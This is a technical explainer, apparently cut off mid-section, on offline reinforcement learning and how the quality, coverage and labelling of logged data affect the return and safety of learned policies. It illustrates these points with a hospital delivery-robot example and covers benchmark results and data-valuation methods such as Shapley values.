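# Offline reinforcement learning and the valuation of training data: how data quality affects the safety of learned policies

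## Background: learning a policy from a fixed log

Offline reinforcement learning, also known by the older name batch reinforcement learning, is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a rule for making decisions from records of past decisions, without trying anything out while it learns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, observes what follows and adjusts. This is hard to accept where errors injure people or break equipment. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as an example. Deploying a half-trained program on patients would be unacceptable, but hospitals hold treatment histories that record what physicians did and how their patients fared.

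The learner has only the records, so their flaws matter a great deal. Data valuation tries to measure how much each piece of training data matters by assigning it a number for its effect on, or usefulness to, the trained system. Both subjects bear on the practical question of which records make a learned policy unsafe and whether anyone can find them before deployment.

### The basic terms, with a delivery robot

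Suppose a hospital has kept a year of logs from a robot that carries medicines between wards. The robot's state at each second consists of its position, speed, battery charge, destination and distance from nearby people. It takes an action, such as changing speed or direction. The next state depends partly on chance, because a door may open or a visitor may step out. The robot also receives a reward, a number that its designers chose to express the task. Here it is −1 for each second on the way and +200 on delivery.

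A Markov decision process formalizes this description. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

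Each recorded step is a transition, which consists of a state, the action taken, the reward, the next state and, if recorded, a cost that marks unsafe steps. A trajectory is the sequence of transitions in one episode, which here is one delivery. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over the trajectory, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Without discounting, a delivery that takes 120 seconds has a return of 200 − 120 = 80, and one that takes 90 seconds has a return of 110. At forty deliveries a day, the year's log holds 14,600 trajectories and roughly 1.75 million transitions. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the logged actions. It is often a mixture; here the manufacturer's navigation program drove most of the time, and a technician with a joystick took over when the robot got stuck.

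A value function estimates the return still to come. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The two are linked step by step:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V^\pi(s')\right].$$

The value of an action, written $Q$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Many algorithms learn $Q$ by repeatedly adjusting their estimate towards this sum on logged transitions. The same method estimates future cost when costs replace rewards.

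### Two ways of using the log

Behaviour cloning ignores the rewards and trains a policy to predict the logged action from the logged state, much as a classifier learns to predict a label from an image. Trajectories that people or expert controllers record for this purpose are called demonstrations. A policy cloned from the hospital's log would reproduce the technician's clumsy turns along with the good ones, in proportion to how often they occur.

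Offline reinforcement learning also uses the rewards, so it can in principle do better than the behaviour policy. One way is to join pieces of different trajectories. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) calls this stitching. For example, an algorithm given trips from A to B and from B to C can learn to go from A to C. The hazard is extrapolation error, a wrong value estimate for an action that is rare in the log. The usual precaution is pessimism, which lowers the value estimates for such actions. Five algorithms recur in the literature, and they differ mainly in how they keep the policy close to the logged data.

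*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which trains a generative model to propose actions similar to the logged ones and picks the proposal with the highest estimated value. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions the learned policy tends to choose and raises those of logged actions. If this penalty is strong enough, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value.

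TD3+BC modifies the online algorithm TD3 by subtracting the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged action from the policy's objective. With little more than this term, Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, got results close to the best of the time. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never evaluates an unlogged action during training. It estimates the value of a state with an average that gives more weight to the better logged actions. It then trains the policy to imitate the logged actions, weighting each transition by $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s)))$ so that actions better than that estimate count for more.

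*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) does not use value functions. It trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next action from recent states and actions and the return still to come in that trajectory. At deployment, the operator enters a high desired return and the model generates actions to match. Researchers still build on these methods. For example, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) builds a new safety method from IQL's value estimates and an update modelled on TD3+BC.

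### What "low-quality data" can mean

Low-quality data most often means data with low return. For example, a delivery robot may have moved slowly or taken long routes, filling the log with slow deliveries. This hurts behavior cloning most directly, because cloning trains a policy to imitate the logged actions rather than improve on them.

A log can also have narrow coverage, meaning that it represents little of what a policy would see and do. If the navigation program always took the same corridor, the log doesn't show what to do when that corridor is blocked, even if every delivery was excellent. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures return by the normalised average over trajectories, and coverage by the normalised number of distinct state-action pairs. There is often a trade-off between the two. A random policy tries many actions, but, as *Offline Reinforcement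 Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out, only in the states that random behaviour can reach.

Whether data quality or coverage matters more seems to depend on the task. *Learning to Control Autonomous Fleets from Observation via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that a better behaviour policy did not reliably produce a better learned one, and that diversity accounted for much of the difference. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found that performance in factory scheduling depended on coverage rather than trajectory quality. It attributes this result to a dense reward that exactly matches the objective and to trajectories of equal length. A hospital robot has neither, at least not with the reward above, so one should not apply the finding there without testing it.

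Wrong labels are a third kind of defect, which return and coverage statistics may miss entirely. If the robot's proximity sensor failed in March, the log records that month's near-collisions with a cost of zero. Correctly labeled data can still be a problem if it comes from a different environment. If the hospital moved a wall in June, or replaced the robot with a heavier one that brakes more slowly, the older transitions are accurate but reflect probabilities that no longer hold.

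Finally, a log can contain unsafe behaviour, such as a fast trip through a crowded waiting room. The log may record the trajectory and its cost correctly, and the return is probably high. Whether the trajectory harms the learned policy depends on whether the algorithm uses the cost, which behaviour cloning does not.

These defects need different repairs. Collecting more driving data improves coverage, and relabelling recovers the costs for March, but neither restores the missing wall. "Poor data leads to unsafe policies" is therefore several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

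### What "unsafe policy" can mean

Most research on safe offline learning counts a policy as safe if its total cost stays under a set limit. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost $c_t \geq 0$ at each step and a limit $\kappa$ on the expected total:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le \kappa.$$

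For the robot, $c_t$ might be 1 for every second in which it passes within half a metre of a person at speed. The constraint applies to the average cost, so a policy that makes 99 deliveries at zero cost and one at a cost of 500 satisfies a limit of 10, because its average is 5. Keswani and colleagues likewise object that the criterion bounds the aggregate and does not address violations at individual states. They work instead with feasible states, those from which some policy can avoid every future violation.

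The one delivery at a cost of 500 is unsafe in another sense. It is a catastrophic failure, a single event so bad that a good average can't make up for it. There is some evidence that offline training is prone to such failures. Fujimoto and Gu compared the worst of ten evaluation episodes with the average for finished policies. Policies trained online with TD3 typically varied little from episode to episode, while those trained with any of the offline algorithms, including their own, varied widely. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policies generalise poorly to states they never met in training. Because they measured return rather than harm, their result shows erratic performance, which is dangerous only where a bad episode has dangerous consequences.

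A policy may also be unsafe because it does worse than the system it replaces. Checking for this requires comparing returns, but no cost signal. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two copies of the same algorithm on the same stream of transitions from a simulated hopping robot, but only one copy controlled the robot and generated the data. The passive copy ended up performing far worse in every trial. If a hospital replaced its delivery robot's navigation program with such a policy, medicines would arrive late, even if the robot never came near anyone.

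### The benchmarks D4RL and DSRL

Two collections of logs supply most of the numbers in this literature. D4RL, the work of Fu and colleagues, covers return only. Its tasks include simulated walking robots, mazes, a robot hand and driving, typically with about a million transitions each. Several logs may belong to one task. For the walking robots, the "medium" log comes from a policy whose training Fu and colleagues stopped early, "medium-replay" holds everything that policy experienced up to that point, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data in equal parts. Researchers train on the log and then run the policy in the simulator. The score is

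$$100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}},$$

so 0 is the level of random actions and 100 that of a reference expert. All logs for one environment share the same reference values. For the running robot HalfCheetah these are −280 and 12,135, as *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists them, and a return of 6,000 therefore scores about 51. Scores above 100 are possible, and "expert" means different things in different tasks: sometimes a trained policy, sometimes a hand-written controller or an estimate of the maximum.

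Chen and colleagues compared cloning with CQL, an offline reinforcement learning method. On HalfCheetah's medium log, the two scored almost the same, 43.1 for cloning and 44.4 for CQL. On the medium-replay log, which mixes early, clumsy attempts with later, competent ones, cloning scored only 4.3, while CQL scored 46.2. But on the same kind of log for the Walker robot, cloning scored higher, 36.9 to 26.7.

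DSRL, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adds costs to the logged data. They trained policies under many different cost limits on 38 simulated tasks, pooled the trajectories and thinned out near-duplicates. The more than 75,000 trajectories that remained range from safe and slow to fast and reckless. They also supply filters that damage the logs in controlled ways, including one that deliberately mislabels high-cost trajectories by marking their cost as low and raising their rewards.

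DSRL normalises return between the lowest and highest returns observed for the task, usually reported as 0 and 1 in published tables. A DSRL return of 0.5 is not comparable with a D4RL score of 50. The highest observed return may come from an unsafe trajectory, so a safe policy may be unable to reach 1. The normalised cost is the policy's average cost divided by the limit. A value below 1 counts as safe, and a value of 13 means thirteen times the permitted cost. Because the cost is averaged over episodes, a policy with a value of 0.9 can still far exceed the limit in individual episodes.

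Both benchmarks depend on a simulator to measure how well the learned policy performs. Fu and colleagues chose simulation partly because they judged that off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's performance from the old log alone, was not yet reliable enough. The owner of a real robot must either go without this measurement or test the policy among real people.

### Valuing data for return and for safety

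A record can be valuable because training on it raises the policy's return or because it lowers the policy's cost, and these two values can differ, even in sign. For example, the fast trip through the waiting room has a return of 110, compared with 80 for the careful trip, so any method that ranks trajectories by return will put the fast trip near the top. IQL's weights and Decision Transformer's high target return also favor the fast trip unless the reward includes the cost.

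Liu and colleagues used behavior cloning to train two policies on each DSRL log, one on all the trajectories and one on only those that met the cost limit. Four of their tasks show how differently the two measures can respond to the same change in the data.

| Task | Return, all data | Cost, all data | Return, safe data only | Cost, safe data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, speed limit | 0.79 | 3.88 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
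| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 0.97 | 13.1 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Car driving to a goal | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Hard road, sparse traffic | 0.42 | 1.8 | 0.17 | 3.25 |

For the Walker, the unsafe trajectories had no visible effect on return but determined whether the policy was safe. Valuing the data by return would have given them, as a group, a value of about zero. For the car, the clone was already safe, and dropping the unsafe trajectories reduced its return by more than a third while improving safety little. On the hard road, the clone trained only on safe data did worse on both return and safety. Most of these differences are not small, but the small ones mean little because the results are averages over three cost limits, three random seeds and 20 evaluation episodes.

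The safety value of a record also depends on the learning algorithm. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to imitate a fast trajectory through the waiting room like any other example. For an algorithm that estimates future cost, the same trajectory may be the only evidence that speed is dangerous there, so deleting the bad example would also delete that evidence.

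## How flaws in the log reach the learned policy

Most simply, a policy can pick up a flaw by imitation. If the technician who drives the hospital robot clips the wall at a certain corner on one trip in ten, a policy that copies the technician perfectly will do the same. A longer log of the same driving brings the policy closer to that rate but does not correct the error.

Weighting the logged actions by their estimated value reduces the copying but does not end it. IQL's weight, $\exp(\beta(Q-V))$, is always above zero. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that training can therefore raise the probability of every action in the log, good or bad. Positions and speeds hardly ever repeat exactly, so a large network can memorise the action logged in each state and reproduce the logged behaviour, as it would without the weights.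 A larger $\beta$ suppresses the bad actions more strongly, but the policy then learns from only a handful of transitions, because a transition with weight $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight $e^{2}$. Park and colleagues saw severe overfitting from this cause in a maze task with 100,000 logged transitions.

### Extrapolation error and how it spreads

A method that improves on the logged behavior has to estimate the value of actions that are not in the log. A neural network returns an estimate for any action, even one unlike anything in the log, and that estimate may be far too high or far too low. These errors do not cancel out, because the algorithm picks the action with the highest estimate, which is usually an overestimate when there are many unlogged actions to choose from.

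In online training, the robot would try the overvalued action, do badly, and lower its estimate. The error stays in offline training because the robot can't try the action. *Learning to Control Autonomous Fleets from Observation via Offline Reinforcement Learning* explains that nothing in training forces the value of an unlogged action to agree with the reward and next state that the action would really produce. Fujimoto and colleagues blamed this extrapolation error for the collapse of their passive hopping-robot learner.

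The error also travels. Q-learning, the family to which CQL belongs, moves each estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

the reward plus the discounted value of the best-looking next action. This use of one estimate to train another is known as bootstrapping. Suppose that just before a swing door the log contains only the action "slow down", with a true value of 50, and the network assigns 70 to the unlogged action "speed up". The state one step earlier inherits an excess of $\gamma \times 20$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state ten steps earlier on the same route still has an excess of about 18. A single bad guess at the door has made the whole corridor look too good.

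*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. In the first state, action A gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode 99% of the time; otherwise it leads to the second state. Action B gives a reward of −10 and always leads to the second state. In the second state, A gives −35 and B gives 30, and either action ends the episode. The best policy is to choose A in the first state and B in the second. However, the value estimator uses one shared weight $w$ for action A, so that A's value is $w$ in the first state and $1.25w$ in the second. No value of $w$ fits both states, so training reaches a compromise that depends on the make-up of the log.

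If half of the logged A-transitions come from each state, $w$ settles near 22. A then scores 22 and B scores 20 in the first state, while A scores 28 and B scores 30 in the second. Both choices are right, but by a margin of only 2. If 70% of the A-transitions come from the first state, $w$ rises to about 49, and A in the second state scores 61 although its true value is −35. Bootstrapping carries this error to the first state, where B now scores 61 − 10 = 51 and beats A. Both choices are now wrong, even though every logged transition is accurate and the log contains every action. Santos and colleagues found that the policy fails in both states once the first state's share exceeds about 65%.

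Errors can grow much larger than this. Santos and colleagues also trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm without pessimism, on logs from a simulated grid. The average error of its value estimates was 0.05 when the log contained all states and actions equally often, and about 245,000 on the worst log.

### Drift into unlogged states

A policy that does well in every logged state can still fail at deployment, because its small mistakes lead it into states the log doesn't cover. Suppose a delivery robot trained by behavior cloning has a 1% chance each second of straying from the logged states. Over a 120-second trip, the chance that it strays at least once is $1 - 0.99^{120}$, or about 70%. Once it strays, it has no examples to follow, so it becomes more likely to make further mistakes.

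*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) bounds the loss from states missing from the log. If a clone acts at random in those states and no trajectory's total reward can exceed 1, the expected loss from them is at most about $|S|H/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of states, $N$ is the number of logged transitions, and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective length of the task. If the log comes from a perfect expert, no other algorithm can guarantee a noticeably smaller loss, because the rewards along the expert's path carry no information about what to do off it.

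Park and colleagues measured the drift directly by comparing the policy's actions with an expert's in three sets of states: states in the training data, states in held-out logged trajectories, and states the policy reached when it ran. They trained IQL offline on six D4RL tasks and then let it continue learning in the simulator. In many of the tasks, performance rose and the error fell on the states the policy itself reached, while the error on both sets of logged states stayed flat. So the offline policies were already about as good as they would get on states like those in the log, and their weakness was in other states. Park and colleagues acknowledge that distance from one expert's action is a poor measure of error where several quite different actions are equally good.

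They also trained two clones on the same maze log, changing only how the network received the robot's position, with no loss of information. The two clones had nearly identical errors on training and held-out data, but performed very differently in the maze. Testing them on held-out records before release would therefore not have shown which one performed better.

### When the log covers enough

Theorists express the adequacy of a log as a ratio. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the optimal policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, and $\mu(s,a)$ the share of the log that consists of the same pair. The coverage coefficient is the smallest number $C^*$ such that

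$$\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^* \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

If the best delivery route spends 2% of its time in a narrow doorway and only 0.5% of the log was recorded there, the ratio there is 4. If the doorway never appears in the log, no finite $C^*$ exists. A log from the optimal policy has $C^* = 1$. A log from a faultless expert can still have a higher $C^*$, for example if all recorded trips start at the pharmacy but the deployed robot starts at the loading dock.

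Kumar and colleagues used this coefficient to compare cloning with a pessimistic algorithm. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most that each can lose against the optimal policy is

$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N}, \qquad \text{pessimistic: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}.$$

The first term for cloning is the loss from copying imperfect actions. It does not contain $N$, so more data does not lower it. With $H = 100$ and $C^* = 1.01$, it is already 0.5, half of the highest possible return. Both terms of the pessimistic bound shrink as the log grows, and four times as much data halves the main one. These bounds are worst-case guarantees rather than forecasts, and nobody can calculate $C^*$ for a real log because that would require knowing the optimal policy.

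Good coverage of the optimal policy is also not always enough. The pessimistic bound above applies to a table with a separate entry for each state and action, but practical algorithms estimate values with networks that generalise. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that a learner that generalises may need a huge log even if the coverage ratio is at most 2 and it only has to choose among four candidate value functions, one of which is correct.

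Their construction hides the link between the first action and its consequences. Two opening actions lead to two large groups of intermediate states that look alike to the learner, but only one group leads to a state where the log shows the best final action. The learner could tell the openings apart by their immediate rewards, but these differ on average by only a small amount $\Delta$, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ samples to detect. It could also wait for the same intermediate state to appear at the end of one transition and the start of another, which takes about $\sqrt{|S|}$ samples. Both methods need many samples when $\Delta$ is small and there are many states.

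### The pessimistic penalty

Pessimism counters extrapolation error by subtracting a penalty from the estimated value of each action in each state, with a larger penalty when there is less evidence. In its simplest form, the penalty is $c/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the log contains that action in that state and $c$ sets the strength. The penalty uses a square root because the error of an average of $n$ independent observations shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

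Suppose a state offers two actions, and the episode ends after either. The log contains the safe action 100 times, with a mean reward of 1. It contains the dangerous action once, on an occasion when luck was good and the reward was 3. A greedy learner compares 3 with 1 and takes the dangerous action every time. A clone takes it in 1 case out of 101, or about 1%. A pessimistic learner takes the safe action only if

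$$1 - \frac{c}{\sqrt{100}} > 3 - \frac{c}{\sqrt{1}}, \quad \text{that is, if } c > \frac{2}{0.9} \approx 2.2.$$

At $c = 1$ the scores are 0.9 for the safe action and 2 for the dangerous one, so the learner still takes the dangerous action every time and does far worse than the clone. At $c = 3$ the scores are 0.7 and 0, so the learner takes the safe action.

The threshold depends on how many times each action appears in the log. If the dangerous action had gone well twice, $c$ would have to exceed 3.3. If the log contained the safe action only four times, $c$ would have to exceed 4. If the log contained the dangerous action 100 times with an average reward of 3, no value of $c$ would stop the policy from choosing it. The penalty measures a lack of evidence, not danger, so whether it makes the policy safe depends on the log.

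The penalty that Kumar and colleagues analysed is more refined. Its largest terms also shrink with $1/\sqrt{n}$, but one of them grows as the values of the possible next states vary more. Their algorithm subtracts the penalty at every update, and bootstrapping carries it back to earlier states, just as it carries overestimates. A state therefore also loses value if it leads to others that the log covers poorly.

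Counting works only where states repeat. CQL needs no counts, so it can handle continuous states. But someone still has to choose its settings, and testing several on a real robot defeats the purpose of learning offline. On expert data from a medium-sized maze, Kumar and colleagues' CQL reached the goal in 20.8% of attempts with its original settings and in 55.9% after they adjusted the training using only the log. Cloning reached it in 53.2%.

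### Experiments on quality and coverage

If much of the harm comes from unlogged states and thin evidence, a log that includes mistakes could be worth more than a flawless one. Kumar and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms. They trained a clone on trajectories from a scripted expert, and CQL on the same amount of data from a noisy version of the script, including failed attempts. They also trained CQL on the expert data, which separates the effect of the algorithm from that of the log. The figures are success rates in percent.

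| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

Changing the algorithm helped in all three tasks, but changing the data helped more. In the longest task, switching from cloning to CQL added 9 points, and switching to noisy data added another 62. Under Kumar and colleagues' theory, the largest gains should come in long tasks, because with enough coverage of the optimal route, a pessimistic learner's loss can grow with $\sqrt{H}$, compared with $H$ for a clone of the expert. However, the expert-data averages come from only three random seeds, and tuned CQL did not beat cloning on every expert log. It did better across seven Atari video games combined, but on human demonstrations of a robot hand opening a door, it succeeded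 in 79.1% of attempts, compared with 86.3% for cloning.

Park and colleagues varied the noise more gradually, adding different amounts to an expert's actions while collecting data for two tasks, moving a four-legged robot through a maze and turning a pen with a robot hand. They then trained IQL on logs of several sizes. Performance generally improved as the noise widened the coverage, even though the logged actions got worse. They advise practitioners to prioritize coverage over optimality, particularly around the states that a good policy is likely to visit.

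How much a learner gains from such a log depends on how it turns estimated values into a policy. Park and colleagues compared IQL's usual weighted cloning with a method that, like TD3+BC, moves the policy's own action towards higher estimated value while keeping it near the logged one. Both used the same method of estimating values. On a walking task whose log came from exploration with no attempt to do the task, weighted cloning scored 99 and the other method scored 191. Weighted cloning can only blend logged actions, and few of the actions in this log were good.

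Santos and colleagues generated their own logs for six small tasks so that they could control quality and coverage separately. Their behaviour policies ranged from optimal through random to deliberately bad. In one set of logs, the policy chose a random action on a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps and the best action on the rest. When $\epsilon$ was small, DQN did poorly even though the trajectories were nearly perfect. When they added transitions so that every state-action pair appeared at least once, DQN improved substantially in all six tasks. CQL learned well from the narrow logs without the added transitions, because its penalty kept errors in neighbouring states from spreading to the good path.

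Both algorithms earned lower returns the further the log's distribution was from that of the nearest optimal policy, even when the log contained every possible state-action pair. The tasks were almost deterministic and the networks were large enough to represent the true values, so neither chance nor limited capacity explains the result. Santos and colleagues suspect that an unbalanced log contains too few transitions along the good route for value estimates to propagate back along it.

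### Pooling the logs of different robots

Bad data can also make it harder for a policy to learn the good behaviour in the same log. Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, trained a single policy to control 16 simulated walking robots, of which nine had four legs, six had two and one had six. The logs held a million steps per robot. In the poorest logs, 70% of the steps came from the early, clumsy phase of a learner's training and 30% from its late, expert phase.

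IQL and cloning performed equally well on pure expert data. On the 70% suboptimal data, IQL had a higher average return than cloning on the forward-walking task (36.6 versus 30.5), but a lower one on the backward-walking task (38.7 versus 41.4). The two tasks differ only in the commanded direction, so the common advice to use reinforcement learning for poor data and cloning for good data is at best a rule of thumb.

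Results differ enormously between robots, which the averages don't show. The next table gives IQL's returns for walking forwards, first with a separate policy for each robot and then with the shared policy.

| Robot | Expert log, separate | 70% suboptimal, separate | 70% suboptimal, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 (four legs) | 53.5 | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| Unitree H1 (two legs) | 54.1 | 54.5 | 6.0 |
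| Unitree G1 (two legs) | 79.1 | 78.9 | 0.9 |
| Cassie (two legs) | 79.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Robotis OP3 (two legs) | 89.3 | 102.6 | 98.3 |

The same proportion of bad data ruined Cassie's policy, made no difference to the H1's and improved the OP3's. Sharing data between robots rescued the Go2's policy, because data from eight other four-legged robots was available. But it ruined the policies of the H1 and the G1, which had both learned well from their own poor logs. When the data came from experts, sharing did these two robots little or no harm.

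Abe and colleagues trace the failures to conflicting gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the network's parameters. The more suboptimal data the logs contained, and the more varied the robots were, the more often two robots' gradients pointed in opposing directions. Among the robots that sharing had strongly helped or harmed, those whose gradients agreed more with the others' tended to gain more ($r = 0.815$). They then updated the policy for one group of similarly built robots at a time, which raised the average return on the forward log from 37.6 to 52.0. Nearly half of the improvement came from more frequent updates, since the ungrouped method reached 44.2 with the same number of updates.

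### When suboptimal data helps and when it hurts

Suboptimal transitions most help an algorithm that uses rewards when the mistakes lie close to a good route and can be identified as mistakes from their rewards. A log needs some of these transitions so that the learner can compare actions. If the hospital's navigation program always reacts to a given situation in the same way, its log pairs each state with a single action, and the learner has nothing to compare. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* describes such fixed rules as very hard to outperform from their own logs.

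The advantage of reinforcement learning over cloning also depends on the task. Kumar and colleagues distinguish critical states, where only a few actions are acceptable, from states where many are. In an open hall, many directions lead to the ward, and a learner can find out from the rewards that they are all acceptable, but at a narrow doorway it has to be exact. Reinforcement learning has the largest advantage where critical states are few, and loses it where any wrong step is fatal, as on a cliff edge.

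Suboptimal data clearly harms cloning, which copies it. It also harms value-based learners if the log lies far from any good policy, or if one network must serve robots that learn different things from their mistakes. Large comparisons agree that the effect of data quality depends largely on the algorithm. In 6,750 training runs, *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that DQN and its relatives needed high coverage, that algorithms which stay close to the logged behaviour did well with either high returns or high coverage, and that cloning performed about as well as the best of them when returns were high. *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which studies very large groups of interacting agents, found that performance was closely related to coverage and only weakly to trajectory quality, except in logs that were wholly expert or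 wholly random.

All these studies measure return or task success, and none separately measures unsafe behavior, so they cannot show whether noisy data makes a policy safer. When only success is rewarded, a robot arm that knocks over two objects while reaching for a third can earn as much reward as one that moves cleanly. The failed attempts that proved so useful also harmed no one because they took place in a simulator, whereas a hospital that wanted the same kind of log would have to let its robot fail around patients.

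### Scoring a whole log before training

Companies often have several logs and can afford to work with only a few. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021), in *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two quick indicators for this choice. The first, estimated relative return improvement (ERI), compares the best trajectory with the average one:

$$\text{ERI} = \frac{\max R - \bar{R}}{\bar{R}}.$$

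If a robot's deliveries have an average return of 80 and a best return of 110, ERI is 0.375. A high ERI means the log's best behaviour, which an algorithm might copy, is much better than its average. The second indicator, estimated action stochasticity (EAS), measures exploration. To compute it, one trains a network to predict the mean and standard deviation of the logged action in each state, then averages the standard deviations over the log. A combined indicator, COI, ranks the logs by both measures and gives the ERI rank twice the weight of the EAS rank.

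Swazinna and colleagues compared these rankings with how much published algorithms had improved on each log's average return, across 28 logs. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the logs came in the same order on both measures.

| Logs | ERI | EAS | COI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 from a simulated industrial plant | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 12 from simulated walking robots | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

This agreement is impressive for indicators that require so little work, but some of it results from how the measures are defined. Both ERI and the achieved improvement divide by the log's average return, so a log with a very low average tends to rank high on both. The ranking can also be wrong for individual logs. On one that mixed medium and expert data, CQL ended up below the log's average return, although imitating the better half of the data would have improved on that average by 50%. Swazinna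 and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the state space a log covers by comparing the range of each state variable with its possible range, but they found no relation to performance.

SACo, the coverage index of *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compares the number of distinct state-action pairs in a log with the number in a reference log of the same size from the same task, usually the record of a learner's whole online training. This number has a theoretical basis in deterministic tasks, where its logarithm is an upper limit on the log's entropy, a standard measure of how evenly the visits are spread. The index is harder to apply to a real robot because it has no record of online training to serve as the reference, and its continuous measurements make nearly every pair distinct unless they are rounded. A log with broad coverage may also contain little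 data near the states that a good policy uses, so *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* adds a third measure, the density of the data around those states.

Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, instead ask how far the logged behaviour is from random behaviour. Their Bellman-Wasserstein distance takes three steps. The first is to learn the value function $Q^\beta$ of the behaviour policy from the log. Next, each logged action $a$ gets a random counterpart $a'$ in the same state, and a formula assigns a cost to the pair:

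$$c = Q^\beta(s,a') - \lVert a' - a \rVert^2.$$

Optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions at the lowest total cost, gives the log a score. Computing it takes about 10,000 updates on one consumer graphics card, far fewer than training a policy. On D4RL logs for three walking robots, the score rose with data quality. It also predicted the combined performance of several offline algorithms better than average rewards or average values did.

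It is less clear what the score measures. The formal definition uses the difference above, but the paper's list of contributions gives the cost as a product of the two terms, and the two versions treat distance in opposite ways. With the difference, the score falls as logged actions get further from random ones, so a rise with quality would have to come from $Q^\beta$, which is higher for any log with good returns. The method also treats random behaviour as the worst case, although some of the industrial logs that Swazinna and colleagues used came from a controller that did much worse than random actions.

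All of these scores can rate a dangerous log highly. If the best return of 110 comes from the fast trip through the waiting room, the ERI of 0.375 measures how much the hospital could gain by copying that trip. One could apply the same formulas to recorded costs instead of rewards, but none of these papers does so.

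## Valuing data by leaving it out: retraining and Shapley values

To decide which of its 14,600 trajectories to delete, the hospital needs a score for each one rather than for the whole log. The most direct way to learn what one trajectory contributes is to train one policy with it and another without it, then compare their performance. We write $v(S)$ for the utility function, which gives the performance of a policy trained on the subset $S$ of the log. Performance can mean average return, success rate, or the negative of the safety violation rate.

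### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The leave-one-out value of trajectory $i$ in a log $D$ is the utility lost by deleting it:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, a paper now better known as *Data Shapley*, proposed a different measure. They borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, and treated each piece of training data as a player. For a log of $n$ pieces, the formula averages the contribution of piece $i$ over subsets of every size:

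$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

Equivalently, the pieces can be added one at a time, with retraining after each addition. The change in utility when piece $i$ is added, averaged over all possible orders, is $\phi_i$.

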